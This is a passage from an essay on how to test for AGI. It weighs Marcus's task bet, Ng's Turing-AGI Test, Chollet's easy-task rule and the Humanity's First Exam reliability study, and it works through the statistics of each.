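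One reader worried that a single lucky success might count, which would weaken the bet as a sufficient test. If a model writes a brief with no invented cases only one time in five, it has an 89 percent chance of producing at least one such brief in ten attempts. The judges have broad discretion, however, and could insist on consistent results.

The terms also leave unclear whether one system has to do all eight tasks. They refer to "AI systems", and a reader suggested that a specialized program such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, might make the Nobel-worthy discovery. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a related prediction by Marcus that no "single system" would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The AGI Society makes a similar point about GPT-6 Astra, which checked the Navier–Stokes proof but didn't find it. Eight specialized programs that each did one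 task would show no more generality than Deep Blue and a translation program.

In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and Marcus answered by pointing to the ten tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The tasks are very hard, but Marcus published them long before Huang's announcement. A fairer complaint is that Marcus also helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, which doesn't require a machine to write prizewinning books, so a machine could meet one standard and fail the other.

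### An examiner who chooses the job

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) argues that AI teams end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to any test set they can see, and that a fixed set covers only a narrow part of intelligence. Ng proposes the Turing-AGI Test instead. As in the Turing test, the judge can ask anything, but the AI is tested on work rather than conversation.

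The machine, or a skilled professional for comparison, gets a computer with a browser, internet access and video-calling software. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call center operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The machine passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

This test avoids several problems with other tests. Developers can't build a system for one job because they don't know which job is coming. The training period shows whether the machine can learn, and several days is long enough to expose a poor memory.

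But each run covers only one job. If the judges drew jobs at random, a machine that could do 80 percent of them would pass a run four times out of five. A machine would have to pass 59 runs in a row before the judges could say, with the usual 95 percent confidence, that it could do at least 95 percent of jobs. At three days each, 59 runs would take about six months, unless copies of the machine worked at the same time.

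A single failure is also hard to interpret. If the machine and the professional are equally good, chance alone will put the machine behind about half the time, so the judges need to allow a margin or repeat the comparison. Passing at every job is a demanding standard, because the machine would have to match the experts in all of them, which no person can do.

### When nobody can find an easy task that AI fails

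In ARC Prize's 2024 analysis of o3, Chollet wrote that we'll know AGI is here when creating tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI "becomes simply impossible". This rule doesn't require a list of tests or a particular judge.

Under this rule, one easy task that a system can't do shows that it isn't an AGI. Nobody has to list all the tasks beforehand, because anyone can propose one and check that ordinary people find it easy. Following the rules of chess after a few lessons would probably qualify, but beating a good club player wouldn't.

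The rule should cover only intellectual tasks that don't depend on having a human body or upbringing. Tying shoelaces is easy for people but impossible for a model without hands, and French's question about "Flugblogs" is easy for people but might be hard for an intelligent machine that had never lived among them. Even with this limit, a machine that met the rule would only have matched people at what they find easy, which isn't sufficient for AGI under a definition that requires expert work in every field.

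People can still find easy tasks that models sometimes get wrong. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected models' embarrassing mistakes from social media and wrote new questions of the same kinds. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising. They kept a question only if it was simple to explain, needed no expertise, and at least one of five models got it wrong within four tries. They arranged 544 questions into groups of four closely related ones.

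The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. But on average they got all four questions right in only 85.8 percent of the groups. Seventy-three percent of the wrong answers were on questions about seeing.

Kelly and colleagues are right that reliability matters, since a company can't hand over a routine job to a model that sometimes fails at it. But much of the drop from about 97 percent to 86 percent comes from the same arithmetic as in the battery of ten tests. Anyone who got each question right 97 percent of the time and made mistakes at random, such as a slightly careless person, would get four in a row right only 89 percent of the time. These results show that the best models are not perfectly reliable, but the questions aren't clear examples of tasks that are hard for AI.

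If people keep searching and find no such task, that is evidence that none exists, but it isn't proof, because the next person to try might find one. The evidence is stronger if the search was unlikely to miss an existing weakness. Suppose the system had a 10 percent probability of meeting Chollet's rule before the search. Finding nothing raises that to only 11 percent if the search had a 90 percent chance of missing a weakness, but to 69 percent if the chance was 5 percent.

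Philosophers of science call a test severe if it would probably have exposed a false claim. A search for weaknesses is severe only if the people doing it want to find them, so it helps if they work outside the company and are paid for each weakness they find. They should also study the system's earlier mistakes and look for similar ones, as Kelly and colleagues did with pictures. Random questions are a poor way to find a rare weakness. For example, KataGo's weakness in handling encircled groups was discovered only after a program searched for ways to beat it.

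The search also has to start again with each new system. Kelly and colleagues chose their original questions by testing models available in May and June 2026. A high score from a newer model shows that it lacks many of the older models' weaknesses, but it may have others that nobody has looked for. The questions also take only one turn to answer, so they can't show whether a model loses track of a project after three days.

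A tester can estimate how often a search misses weaknesses by trying it on systems with known weaknesses, without telling the searchers what those weaknesses are. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA in much the same way. If the searchers find the weakness in 19 out of 20 such systems, the chance of missing one is about 5 percent. The chance is probably higher for a new system, because the weaknesses that remain in a strong model are likely to be the hardest to find.
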